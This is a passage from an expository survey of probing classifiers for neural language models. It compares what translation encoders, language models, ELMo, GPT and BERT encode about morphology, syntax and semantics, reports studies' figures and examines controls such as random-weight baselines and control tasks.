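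The intervention changed the model's output in the predicted direction, which is evidence that the model uses the information. However, the sample is small. The model got 35 of 41 ordinary sentences right, up from 32, and 18 more of the 369 nonsense sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues compared the intervention with no intervention, but not with an equally large push in a random direction. The procedure also requires the correct grammatical number in advance, so it tests what the representation does and is not a practical way to improve the model. Later experiments such as amnesic probing remove a property from the vectors altogether.

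### Wrong suffixes in Basque

In the English study, the probes often failed to recover the subject's number when the model made a mistake. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, found more of the relevant information intact in Basque. A Basque verb agrees in number with its subject, object and indirect object, and a suffix on each noun phrase marks both its role and its number. Ravfogel and colleagues deleted these suffixes from sentences in the Basque Wikipedia and trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore them. The verbs were unchanged, so the network could predict the suffixes if it linked each noun to the right verb.

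Ravfogel and colleagues then trained probes with two hidden layers to predict a noun's number and its case, which marks its role. When the network had restored the correct suffix, the probes were 95.0 percent accurate on number and 93.5 percent on case, against majority baselines of 67.3 and 61.7 percent. When it had chosen the wrong suffix, the probes were still 74.7 and 69.7 percent accurate. The researchers concluded that the hidden state largely contains the information needed for the correct answer even when the network gives a wrong one.

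The conclusion needs two qualifications. The paper gives no majority baseline for the wrongly handled words, and if that baseline is similar to the one it does report, the classifier beats it by only about eight points. A wrong suffix can also have the correct number. The suffix *-ek* marks a plural subject of a transitive verb and *-ei* a plural indirect object, so a network that confuses them gets only the case wrong. Some of the decodable number information may therefore come from words with case errors.

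To study where the errors might come from, Ravfogel and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether the verb closest to a word governs it. In sentences with the verb *da* ("is"), a linear probe was right 70.2 percent of the time when the network had chosen the correct suffix and 56.2 percent when it had not, against an overall majority baseline of 62.4 percent. They read this as tentative evidence that the network links words to nearby verbs as a shortcut. With a hidden layer, the probe's accuracies were closer together, at 75.6 and 69.3 percent, so part of the gap may reflect how the network stores this information.

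### Later tests of candidate algorithms

Researchers later applied the same method to large Transformers, working out what a probe should find under each candidate algorithm. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to report the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. A Transformer processes all the rearrangements together, so the predictions concern layers instead of time steps. If the model composes the rearrangements one by one, each layer adds one step, and the share of final orders that a probe can decode grows linearly with depth. An associative algorithm combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so the share doubles with each layer. For eight rearrangements, probes on the first three layers would decode 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8 of the orders under the step-by-step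 algorithm, and 2/8, 4/8 and 8/8 under the associative one.

Another candidate algorithm first computes parity (whether the rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps) and then finds the rest associatively. A probe for the final order would improve with depth in the same way for this algorithm and the plain associative one, so Li and colleagues used a second probe, for parity, to distinguish them. This probe should reach full accuracy after a fixed number of layers only if the model computes parity first. They also copied hidden states from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed. The models learned one of the two associative algorithms and showed no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

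*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to descriptions of boxes whose state changes several times. If a model built up the states one after another, the earlier states should be easiest to decode in the earlier layers. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B showed no such order, which favors parallel processing. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for each candidate algorithm's predictions. It then copies the part of the vector that the probe reads, from one sequence into another, and measures whether the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

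These interventions don't always succeed. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes for the carried digits in arithmetic were similarly accurate across layers and models, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries as intended. The models may not use the information these probes decode, or they may use it through a different direction from the one that best predicts it.

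## Translation encoders and training objectives compared with the same probe

A single probe score is hard to interpret, but the difference between two scores is informative if only one thing changed between them. In a controlled comparison, the researcher changes one thing about the encoder, such as its training task, and keeps the probe's form, training procedure and labeled sentences the same. The researcher still has to train a new probe for each encoder, because two networks don't arrange their vectors in the same way.

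Conneau and colleagues applied the same probe to different encoders of whole sentences. Most of the studies below probe the vectors of single words, and the earliest of them examined translation systems. Neural translation systems were by then competitive with older methods, although they were trained only on sentence pairs, with no grammatical labels.

### Grammar in translation encoders

A neural translation system has an encoder and a decoder, as an auto-encoder does, but its decoder produces a translation of the source sentence, one word at a time. Most also have an attention mechanism. Before producing each word, the decoder computes a weight for every source word and uses the weights to average the encoder's vectors.

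In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight tested whether a translation encoder learns English grammar without grammatical labels. From the vector of the whole sentence, they predicted its voice (active or passive), its tense and its top-level syntactic sequence, which is the order of its main parts. From the vectors of single words, they predicted the part of speech and the smallest constituent, which is the smallest phrase containing the word, such as the noun phrase "the house" for "house" in "she slept in the house". The translation encoders did better than English auto-encoders. An auto-encoder can reproduce its input by passing on the words in order, while a translation system often has to produce a different word order and different verb forms, which depend on the grammar of the source.

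### Word structure: characters and depth

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, varied the translation system more systematically. They trained two-layer LSTM systems on transcripts of TED talks, with Arabic, German, French or Czech as the source language. The probe, a network with one hidden layer, predicted either a word's part of speech or a full tag for its morphology (its internal structure, such as endings that mark number or case). The Arabic data has 42 parts of speech and 1,969 morphological tags.

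One comparison was between word-based encoders, which learn a separate vector for each word, and character-based encoders, which compute the vector from the word's letters. For Arabic-to-English systems, switching from words to characters raised part-of-speech accuracy from 80.3 to 93.7 percent on a treebank labeled by hand, and morphological accuracy from 67.7 to 81.7 percent. The gain was largest for words missing from the training data and much smaller for frequent words. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, it was 37.6 points for the missing words, compared with 14.3 overall. Arabic marks definite nouns with the prefix *al-* and many plurals with suffixes, so the letters of an unfamiliar word often reveal its tag.

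The size of this gain depends on the probing data. On the TED transcripts, with labels from an automatic tagger, the same change of input raised part-of-speech accuracy only from 89.6 to 95.4 percent. One likely reason is that the treebank contains more words that were absent from the translation system's training data.

Belinkov and colleagues' second comparison was between layers of the same encoder. In German, word-based vectors gave 91.1 percent accuracy on part of speech before the first layer, 93.6 after it and 93.5 after the second. In French, the figures were 92.1, 95.1 and 94.6. They report that the first layer was always best, although their appendix lists character-based Czech at 79.1 for the first layer and 80.6 for the second. The main results list 79.1 for the second layer, so the appendix probably swaps the two numbers.

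Adding a second layer improved the translations but not the tagging. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system with word input, it raised BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference, by 1.1 points. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure and higher layers focus on meaning. Part-of-speech tags alone can't test the claim about meaning, so their companion study, *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2017), added semantic tags. These ignore part-of-speech distinctions that don't affect meaning and divide parts of speech whose words play different roles. Higher layers did better on the semantic tags, and lower layers tended to do better on part of speech. Belinkov and Durrani (2019) extended the method to syntactic labels and described it as common by then.

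### Does the target language matter?

Belinkov and colleagues tested whether a system learns more about the morphology of its source language when it translates into a language with rich morphology. They trained systems on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. The encoder trained with English, which has the least morphology of the three, gave the best Arabic tags, followed by German and then Hebrew. The differences were small. In the paper's main results for word-based encoders, the Arabic-to-English system scored 80.3 percent on hand-labeled parts of speech and the Arabic-to-Hebrew system scored 78.2.

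One explanation is that the English system learned its task better, since it had the highest BLEU score. But BLEU is not strictly comparable across target languages, because a translation into a language with many word forms can differ from the reference in more ways. Belinkov and colleagues also trained an Arabic auto-encoder on the same data. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a very high BLEU score, but its vectors were worse for tagging than the translation encoders' vectors. Good output therefore does not guarantee that the vectors hold good grammatical information, which agrees with what Adi and colleagues had found for sentence vectors.

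The target language seems to matter less for syntax. In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) trained translation systems from English into six languages and probed the encoders for the labels of the phrases containing each English word. The encoders learned similar syntax whatever the target language, and on several tasks they outperformed recurrent networks trained directly to predict the labels. A simple grammar-based parser was less accurate overall but often did well on sentences the networks got wrong, which suggests that the networks share a limitation.

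### A correction about the decoder

Belinkov and colleagues also probed the decoder's vectors. In the paper as first published, they concluded that a decoder with attention learns "impoverished representations" with little information about morphology. They suggested that attention was responsible, since a decoder that can look back at the source has less need to represent the current target word in detail.

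The corrected version replaces the results and discussion in the paper's fifth section. The decoder now scores 86.7 percent, close to the Arabic-to-English encoder's 89.6 percent, and Belinkov and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder learn representations of similar quality. Attention affects the encoder's vectors more than the decoder's. The other comparisons of input, depth and target language did not change because they concern the encoder.

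Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already cited the original finding as a reason for studying only the encoders of translation systems. Their results support the corrected claim about attention. When they removed attention from a translation system trained on 5 million sentence pairs, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96.0 to 92.9 percent in the encoder's top layer but barely changed in the layer below, from 95.9 to 95.8 percent. The decoder's attention uses the top layer directly, so a drop there is plausible.

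### Language modeling against translation

By 2018, systems could use pretrained word vectors from either ELMo, which took them from language models, or CoVe, which took them from a translation encoder. ELMo's worked better, but its training text was also different. Zhang and Bowman therefore trained LSTMs on the same text with four objectives: language modeling, English-to-German translation, skip-thought (here, predicting the next sentence) and auto-encoding. All the vectors had 1,000 dimensions. One version of the language model read only left to right, and the other combined separate left-to-right and right-to-left models of 500 dimensions each.

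The probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, and its supertag in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), from 1,327. A supertag describes what a word combines with. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, which means that the word takes a noun phrase on its right ("the office") and then one on its left to form a sentence. A probe that predicts the right supertags has recovered much of the sentence's structure.

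The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Zhang and Bowman trained it on 100, 10 and 1 percent of the labeled sentences. The table gives percent accuracies for encoders trained on 5 million sentences. Each result uses the encoder's best LSTM layer and the better of its versions with and without attention. The last row gives the accuracy of a rule that assigns each word its most frequent tag.

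| Encoder | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Language model, left to right | 94.7 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| Auto-encoder | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
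| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

The bidirectional language model was best on both tasks and at every amount of probe data. Even when trained on only 1 million sentences, it scored 96.4 and 92.5 percent with all the probe data, slightly more than translation with 5 million. It also beat skip-thought encoders trained on 63 million sentences. Language modeling also needs only plain text, whereas translation needs sentences paired with their translations.

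However, the language models' margin over translation is less than a point when the probe has all its data. A language model is trained to predict a word at every position, and a tagging probe also makes one prediction per word. Zhang and Bowman point out that this similarity could favor language models on these tasks. Probing for a property of the whole sentence, such as its voice, might give a different ranking.

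Reading direction mattered more than the choice between language modeling and translation. On supertags it also mattered more than training, since the trained left-to-right language model scored 84.0 percent, less than the untrained LSTM. The untrained LSTM reads in both directions, so its vector for "running" contains some trace of "the office", which a left-to-right model has not yet read at that point.

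### Why an untrained LSTM scores so well

The untrained LSTM scores 93.8 percent on part of speech, only about three points below the best trained encoder. It therefore achieves more than half of that encoder's improvement over the most-frequent-tag rule.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing which tag went with which combination of words. With enough labeled examples, it could do this because random weights leave traces of the neighboring words in each vector.

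One way to test this explanation is to train the probe on less data, since a probe with few examples can't memorize many combinations. With 1 percent of the data, supertag accuracy for the untrained LSTM fell by 23 points, from 85.4 to 62.0 percent, below the most-frequent-tag rule. Accuracy for the best language model, trained on 63 million sentences, fell by only nine points. Auto-encoders scored below the untrained LSTM with all the probe data but well above it with 1 percent, so a researcher who used only one of these amounts would draw the wrong conclusion about what auto-encoding teaches.

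Zhang and Bowman also trained a probe to predict nearby words. For example, given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP", the probe had to predict "I". The untrained LSTMs did better on this task than every trained one. Trained encoders therefore keep less information about which words are nearby, but they still give better tags. Their advantage most likely comes from information that generalizes across words with similar grammatical roles, since it cannot come from memorized neighbors. Later edge probing studies used an ELMo with randomized weights as the same kind of control.

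### Phrases higher in the tree

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, asked how much of a sentence's phrase structure a word's vector contains. In "she slept in the house", "house" belongs to a noun phrase, which is part of the prepositional phrase "in the house", which is part of the verb phrase "slept in the house". They call the labels of these phrases the word's parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. A network usually has to take more of the sentence into account to identify the higher phrases.

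The probed networks were four-layer LSTMs trained for dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on), semantic role labeling (identifying who did what to whom), English-to-German translation and language modeling. The probe had a hidden layer of 300 units. The table gives the best percent accuracy for each property, with the layer where it occurred in parentheses. The baseline gives each word its most common label.

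| Property | Baseline | Parsing | Role labeling | Translation | Language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 99.9 (0) | 90.6 (1) | 92.7 (1) | 93.6 (2) |
| Parent | 81.9 | 93.8 (3) | 88.9 (2) | 90.9 (3) | 92.3 (2) |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 82.5 (4) | 75.5 (3) | 77.8 (4) | 78.6 (2) |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 71.8 (4) | 64.5 (3) | 67.5 (4) | 64.2 (2) |

All four networks, including those trained without grammatical labels, contained information about phrases well above the word level. The parser's 99.9 percent accuracy on part of speech is expected, because Blevins and colleagues gave it the correct tags as input.

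They also concluded that accuracy on higher phrases peaks at deeper layers in every network. The table supports this for parsing, role labeling and translation, but the language model peaks at its second layer for all four properties. It still shows a weaker form of the pattern, because its first layer achieves half of the eventual gain over the baseline on part of speech but only a tenth on great-grandparents.

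The ranking of objectives is less clear here than in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. The language model outperforms the translation system on three properties but trails it by more than three points on great-grandparents. Blevins and colleagues warn against comparing the networks' absolute scores because the architecture and settings differed for each task. The language model also had an advantage because its training text came from the same collection as the probing data, while the translation system was trained on a separate corpus.

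### Function words

Part-of-speech and phrase labels reveal little about whether a vector captures the meaning of small words such as "not", "below" and "but". In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), Kim, Patel and colleagues built nine test sets to measure this, with 3,544 examples in total. They changed function words in existing sentences or negated the sentences, and crowd workers labeled the results. In four of the sets, the classifier decides whether a sentence is acceptable. For example, "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" is odd because its two halves don't contrast. In the other five, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

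Kim and colleagues compared seven training tasks on a two-layer LSTM: language modeling, skip-thought, translation, supertagging, natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), predicting the connective between two clauses, and matching captions to images. Language modeling had the best average accuracy, 62 percent, followed by supertagging and inference at 60 and translation at 58. An untrained LSTM got 54 percent, and individual human annotators got 83. Kim and colleagues regard the top three as comparable because the difference is within what they would expect by chance.

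Results varied more on individual test sets. Supertagging scored 82 percent on finding the boundary between two sentences, compared with 71 for language modeling. On negation, inference scored highest at 59 percent, compared with 53 for language modeling and 55 for the untrained LSTM. On spatial expressions, such as "left" and "close", skip-thought and caption matching both scored 40 percent, below the untrained LSTM's 54.

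The caption model's poor score on spatial expressions is surprising, since pictures show where things are. Kim and colleagues looked at the 17 examples with "below" in a related test set on prepositions. On the 11 spatial uses, the caption model and the inference model each got seven right. On the six abstract uses, as in an income "below 125 percent" of the poverty level, the caption model got none right and the inference model got three. Training on images may bias a network toward the concrete senses of prepositions, but 17 examples are too few to establish this, and such a bias would not explain the poor score on spatial expressions.

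The inference model's lead on negation could also be explained by its training data. For the five test sets about whether one sentence follows from another, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, and made the test examples by modifying pairs from it. The inference encoder had also been trained on MultiNLI, so its vectors already suited the classifier's task. The language model had a similar advantage on two of the acceptability sets where it led, those on question words and on "the" versus "a", because their sentences came from a held-out part of the corpus it was trained on.

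BERT averaged 69 percent, but Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights while keeping the other encoders frozen, so this is not a probing result.

### Many objectives and a linear probe

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, widened the comparison to seventeen probing tasks and used a linear probe throughout. They first compared six published encoders, including three versions of ELMo and two of BERT. On the ten tasks with earlier results for comparison, the original ELMo averaged 81.6 and the larger BERT 85.1, compared with 59.9 for static GloVe vectors and 83.4 for the best systems without pretraining. The linear probes did poorly on tasks that need very specific information, such as finding the exact phrases that an "and" joins.

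These averages can't be used to rank the training objectives because the encoders also differed in other ways. BERT was trained on about four times as much text as ELMo. OpenAI's 2018 Transformer, which had the lowest average of the contextual encoders at 75.0, differed from the others in that it read only left to right and used text without capital letters. The missing capitals probably explain part of its low score on finding names, which was 58.1 compared with 82.9 for the original ELMo.

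Liu and colleagues compared language modeling with eleven supervised training tasks, testing the resulting vectors on nine target tasks. With the training dataset held fixed, language modeling gave the best results on average, but for any single target task, training on a closely related task was better. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that supertagging helped most with sentence boundaries. Liu and colleagues got their best results from language modeling on more text, which is possible because the text needs no labels.

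They also measured how much their results depended on the probe. On great-grandparent labels, the original ELMo scored 67.5 with a linear probe, 78.8 with a hidden layer and 85.0 when the probe contained a small LSTM. The last two probes had nearly the same number of weights, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The LSTM probe could combine information from several words' vectors, and some of the useful information was evidently in the vectors of neighboring words. Changing the probe thus moved the score by up to 17.5 points, while the networks that Blevins and colleagues compared differ by less than eight on the same kind of label. A difference between networks can therefore be attributed to their training objectives only if they were tested with the same probe.

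### What else can produce the difference

The amount of training text can change how far apart two objectives appear. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the best skip-thought encoder trained on 1 million sentences scored 90.8 percent on part of speech, five points below translation. With 63 million sentences it reached 95.6, almost the score of a translation encoder trained on 5 million. Language models gained only half a point from the same increase, because they were already near their limit. A comparison at a single size therefore partly measures how quickly encoders learn from each objective. Kim and colleagues used 30.3 million training examples for language modeling but only 38,000 for supertagging. The two objectives nearly tied, which suggests that encoders learn more per example from supertagging, though each supertagging example needs an expert's labels.

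Genre is harder to control for. An encoder trained on text similar to the probing data learns better vectors for the words and constructions in that data, whatever its training objective. Kim and colleagues found that vocabulary overlap between training and test data did not significantly predict accuracy, but this check doesn't cover similarity in style or sentence structure.

Architecture can matter as much as the objective. Liu and colleagues tested an LSTM and a Transformer version of ELMo, trained with the same objective on the same text. The LSTM averaged 81.6 and the Transformer 81.0, but the Transformer was three points better at dividing sentences into phrases and over two points worse at judging whether an event really happened. Both differences are larger than the gap of 0.6 points or less between language modeling and translation in Zhang and Bowman's experiment with all the probe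 data. Voita and colleagues later trained the same Transformer with several objectives and compared the resulting vectors without training a probe.

Vector dimension affects the probe as well as the encoder. A linear probe for 45 tags has 45,000 weights if the vectors have 1,000 dimensions and 13,500 if they have 300, so larger vectors make it easier for the probe to fit or memorize the labels. Zhang and Bowman avoided this problem by giving their left-to-right language model as many dimensions as the bidirectional one. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the GloVe vectors had 300 dimensions, fewer than BERT's, so some of the gap in their probing results may come from dimension alone.

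In these studies, language modeling was the best single objective on average, but the models were LSTMs trained on at most tens of millions of sentences. Its lead over translation is small enough that a different architecture or probing task could reverse it, so the ranking may not hold for the much larger Transformers of 2025 and 2026. Most of those are left-to-right language models, the design that scored below an untrained LSTM on supertags. In a strictly left-to-right model, a word's vector contains no information about later words except what the model can predict from the words before them. More training doesn't remove this limitation, so a probe for a property that depends on later words has to use a later word's vector.

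## Edge probing: labelling spans from contextual vectors

By 2018, researchers had probed word vectors for parts of speech, supertags and phrase labels, but they used different probes and data, so their results were hard to compare. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) put eight kinds of grammatical and semantic label into one format and used the same probe design for all of them. They called the method edge probing because each label describes an edge in a graph connecting parts of a sentence. They wanted to know what contextual vectors contain that static word vectors lack.

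### One format for eight kinds of label

A span is one or more consecutive words. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans in it, and the correct labels. The probe predicts the labels from the vectors of the words in those spans.

| Task | Spans | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | A word | Its tag | "brand": noun |
| Constituents | A phrase | Its type | "is a global brand": verb phrase |
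| Dependencies | A word and the word it depends on | Their grammatical relation | "atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject |
| Entities | A name | Its category | "Disney": organization |
| Semantic roles | A verb and a phrase | The phrase's role | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": agent |
| Proto-roles | A verb and a noun | Any number of properties of the participant | "pushed" and "Mary": aware of the event |
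| Coreference | Two mentions | Whether they refer to the same thing | "Disney" and "it": yes |
| Relations | Two nouns | How the things are related | "burst" and "pressure": effect and cause |

Five of the tasks use OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text. The proto-role task uses two datasets, SPR1 and SPR2, and coreference has a second dataset made of Winograd schemas, sentences in which grammar alone doesn't settle what a pronoun refers to. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", for example, "they" could refer to the characters or the audiences. The training sets range from 2.1 million labeled words for part of speech to 1,800 pairs for the Winograd sentences.

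### The probe step by step

Suppose the sentence is "I eat strawberry ice cream" and the task is to name the role of "strawberry ice cream" in relation to "eat". The frozen encoder computes a contextual vector eᵢ for each of the five words. The probe receives only the vectors inside the two spans, so not the one for "I".

The probe first projects each vector eᵢ down to 256 dimensions by computing A⁽ᵏ⁾eᵢ + b⁽ᵏ⁾. It uses a different matrix A and offset b for the first span (k = 1) and the second (k = 2), so it can extract different information from the verb and the phrase.

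The probe then uses attention pooling to combine the projected vectors in each span into one. It scores each word's projection with a learned vector, and a softmax over the span turns the scores into weights. The span's vector is the weighted sum of its projected word vectors. For "strawberry ice cream", the probe might learn to put most of the weight on "cream".

Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer network, which outputs a vector h. The probability of label ℓ is σ(w_ℓ·h + b_ℓ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. The probe makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, whereas a softmax would make the labels compete for probability. Proto-role labelling requires separate predictions because a participant can both be aware of an event and still exist after it. Tenney and colleagues score the predictions by F1, the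 harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the probe predicts).

Hiding the rest of the sentence from the probe is essential to the design. Mary is the agent in "Mary pushed John" and the patient in "John pushed Mary". A probe with access to the whole sentence could learn to infer her role from the word order, but the edge probe receives neither the other words nor the positions of the spans. With static vectors, its input for "pushed" and "Mary" is identical in both sentences, so it must give the same label both times. It can label both correctly only if the encoder has added information about the rest of the sentence to at least one of the two vectors. Probing a single vector for the whole sentence can't localize information to particular spans.

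### Mixing the layers

An encoder with many layers computes many vectors for each word, and the probe needs one. For ELMo, GPT (OpenAI's left-to-right Transformer from 2018) and BERT, Tenney and colleagues used scalar mixing:

eᵢ = γ(s₀h₀,ᵢ + s₁h₁,ᵢ + … + s_L h_L,ᵢ)

Here h₀,ᵢ is the context-free vector of word i, and L is the number of layers above it, which is two for ELMo, 12 for GPT and BERT-base, and 24 for BERT-large. The probe learns γ and the weights s separately for each task. Tenney and colleagues also tried concatenating only the top layer's vector and the context-free one.

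Mixing worked better on average and changed the ranking of the encoders. With only the top layer and the context-free vectors, BERT-large averaged 84.2, slightly below BERT-base at 84.8. With mixing, BERT-large reached 87.3 and BERT-base 86.3. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the most relevant information is in the intermediate layers. Recent models show a similar pattern. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports gains of up to four points in Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models from probing the best location instead of the final layer's output.

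### Contextual vectors against their lexical baselines

The table gives F1 scores for four encoders, including CoVe, the translation encoder. In each cell, the first number is the lexical baseline, which uses the encoder's own context-free vectors, and the second is the score with context. The average weights each test set equally.

| Test set | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
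| Part of speech | 85.7 → 94.0 | 90.4 → 96.7 | 88.2 → 95.0 | 88.1 → 96.9 |
| Constituents | 56.1 → 81.6 | 69.1 → 84.6 | 65.1 → 84.6 | 69.0 → 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 75.0 → 83.6 | 80.4 → 93.9 | 77.7 → 94.1 | 80.2 → 95.4 |
| Entities | 88.4 → 90.3 | 92.0 → 95.6 | 88.6 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 59.7 → 80.4 | 74.1 → 90.1 | 67.7 → 89.7 | 76.5 → 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 72.9 → 79.2 | 75.3 → 84.0 | 71.8 → 86.3 | 75.7 → 91.4 |
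| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 73.7 → 77.1 | 80.1 → 84.8 | 79.2 → 83.1 | 79.6 → 85.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 76.6 → 80.2 | 82.1 → 83.1 | 82.2 → 83.5 | 81.6 → 84.1 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 52.1 → 54.3 | 54.3 → 53.5 | 51.7 → 53.8 | 53.0 → 61.4 |
| Relations | 51.0 → 60.6 | 55.7 → 77.8 | 58.2 → 81.0 | 56.2 → 82.4 |
| Average | 69.1 → 78.1 | 75.4 → 84.4 | 73.0 → 84.4 | 75.2 → 87.3 |

ELMo gains 15.4 points on constituents and 13.6 on dependencies, but only 1.0 on SPR2, where the margin of error is also about a point. CoVe and GPT show a similar pattern. Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on static ones mainly in syntax, and comparatively little in semantics.

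Gains in points can be misleading when the baselines differ. On part of speech, ELMo gains only 6.3 points, from 90.4 to 96.7, but the gap to a perfect score falls from 9.6 points to 3.3, so context removes about two thirds of the errors. By the same calculation, ELMo removes 69 percent of the errors on dependencies, 62 percent on semantic roles, 50 percent on constituents, 35 percent on OntoNotes coreference, 24 percent on SPR1 and only 6 percent on SPR2. Part of speech is therefore among the tasks where context helps most.

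The semantic-role results, split by type of role, also support the conclusion about syntax. On core roles such as agent and patient, which closely follow grammatical subject and object, ELMo improves on the baseline from 73.6 to 92.6. On non-core roles such as purpose and cause, it improves only from 75.4 to 84.1.

Relations seem to contradict the conclusion, since the task is semantic and ELMo gains 22.1 points, but much of that gain may come from vectors that carry information about nearby keywords. A single word elsewhere in the sentence often indicates the relation, as "caused" does for cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave the lexical probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it achieved more than 70 percent of ELMo's gain.

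### Nearby words, random weights and distance

Tenney and colleagues next tested how much of ELMo's advantage comes from a word's immediate neighbors. They added a small convolutional network to the lexical probe so that it could combine each word's static vector with those of its neighbors. Averaged over tasks, a window of one word on each side closed 72 percent of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and a window of two words on each side closed 79 percent.

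The wider window matched ELMo on constituents and achieved 80 to 90 percent of ELMo's performance on part of speech, dependencies and core semantic roles. It fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and non-core roles. This suggests that the large syntactic gains come mostly from nearby words, while the smaller semantic gains depend more on distant ones. The comparison favors the window in one respect, because its weights are trained on the labels and ELMo's are not.

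Another control replaced all of ELMo's weights above the context-free layer with random orthonormal matrices, which mix the numbers in a vector without stretching or shrinking it. This network beat the lexical baseline, but ELMo's learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of the full improvement over that baseline. This is consistent with the window result, since a window can replace much of what ELMo learned even though a random network can't.

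Training contributes much more on some tasks than on others. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on seven of the tasks, using one ELMo layer at a time and measuring accuracy instead of F1. On constituents, the context-free layer scored 75.9 percent, the random network 77.6 and the trained first layer 86.4, so most of the gain over the context-free layer came from training. On dependencies, the scores were 80.9, 90.3 and 94.0, so the random network achieved about 70 percent of the gain. Across the seven tasks, the random network achieved about half the gain, considerably more than in the original experiment.

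The networks differed more clearly when Tenney and colleagues grouped the dependency examples by the number of words between the two spans. Full ELMo's F1 was only seven points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. The windowed probes and the random network got worse quickly as the distance grew. ELMo's vectors therefore contain information about distant words, but distant pairs are a minority, so they have little effect on the overall score.

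### The Winograd result

BERT-large is the only encoder that seems to make real progress on the Winograd sentences. It scores 61.4, compared with 53.0 for its lexical baseline. Half the pairs are positive, so guessing would score about 50. Tenney and colleagues took the improvement as a hint that deeper models might do better on difficult semantic tasks.

The evidence for this is weak. The 95 percent interval is about ±6 points for BERT-large and ±3 for the other encoders. If the lexical baseline also has an interval of ±3 and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is ±√(6² + 3²), or about ±6.7 points, so the 8.4-point gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. If the baseline's interval is ±6, the range includes zero. The range for BERT-large's 6.5-point lead over BERT-base also includes zero.

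The score of 61.4 is an average of five runs, each trained on a random 80 percent of the examples. Some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s, so the result depends heavily on which examples the probe was trained on. Without layer mixing, BERT-large scored 53.8. The OntoNotes results are much better evidence that BERT improved on coreference. BERT-large scored 91.4 on OntoNotes, 7.4 points more than ELMo, with a margin of error of half a point or less.

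### Syntax more than semantics?

The spans come from human annotations, so the probe only has to label them. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the probe receives the first five words as a unit, which a parser would have to find. High scores on constituents therefore don't show that a full parse can be read from the vectors. Hewitt and Manning addressed that harder problem in 2019 by recovering approximate parse trees from the distances between transformed word vectors. But the supplied spans also help the lexical baseline, so they can't explain the whole gain from context.

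A second objection is that the probe is nonlinear and might learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on real parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. The nonlinear probe was almost no better at the real task but much better at memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on random tags also depends on the vectors, since it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one.

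The random-weight ELMo partly answers this objection, because its probe has the same capacity as the one on the trained network. Voita and Titov also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels using a probe that is retrained as more labels arrive. The fewer examples the probe needs to learn the task, the fewer bits it takes. The random network needed 90 percent more bits than ELMo's first layer for constituents, 72 percent more for semantic roles and 27 percent more for coreference. Training therefore made all three tasks easier to learn, but helped least with coreference.

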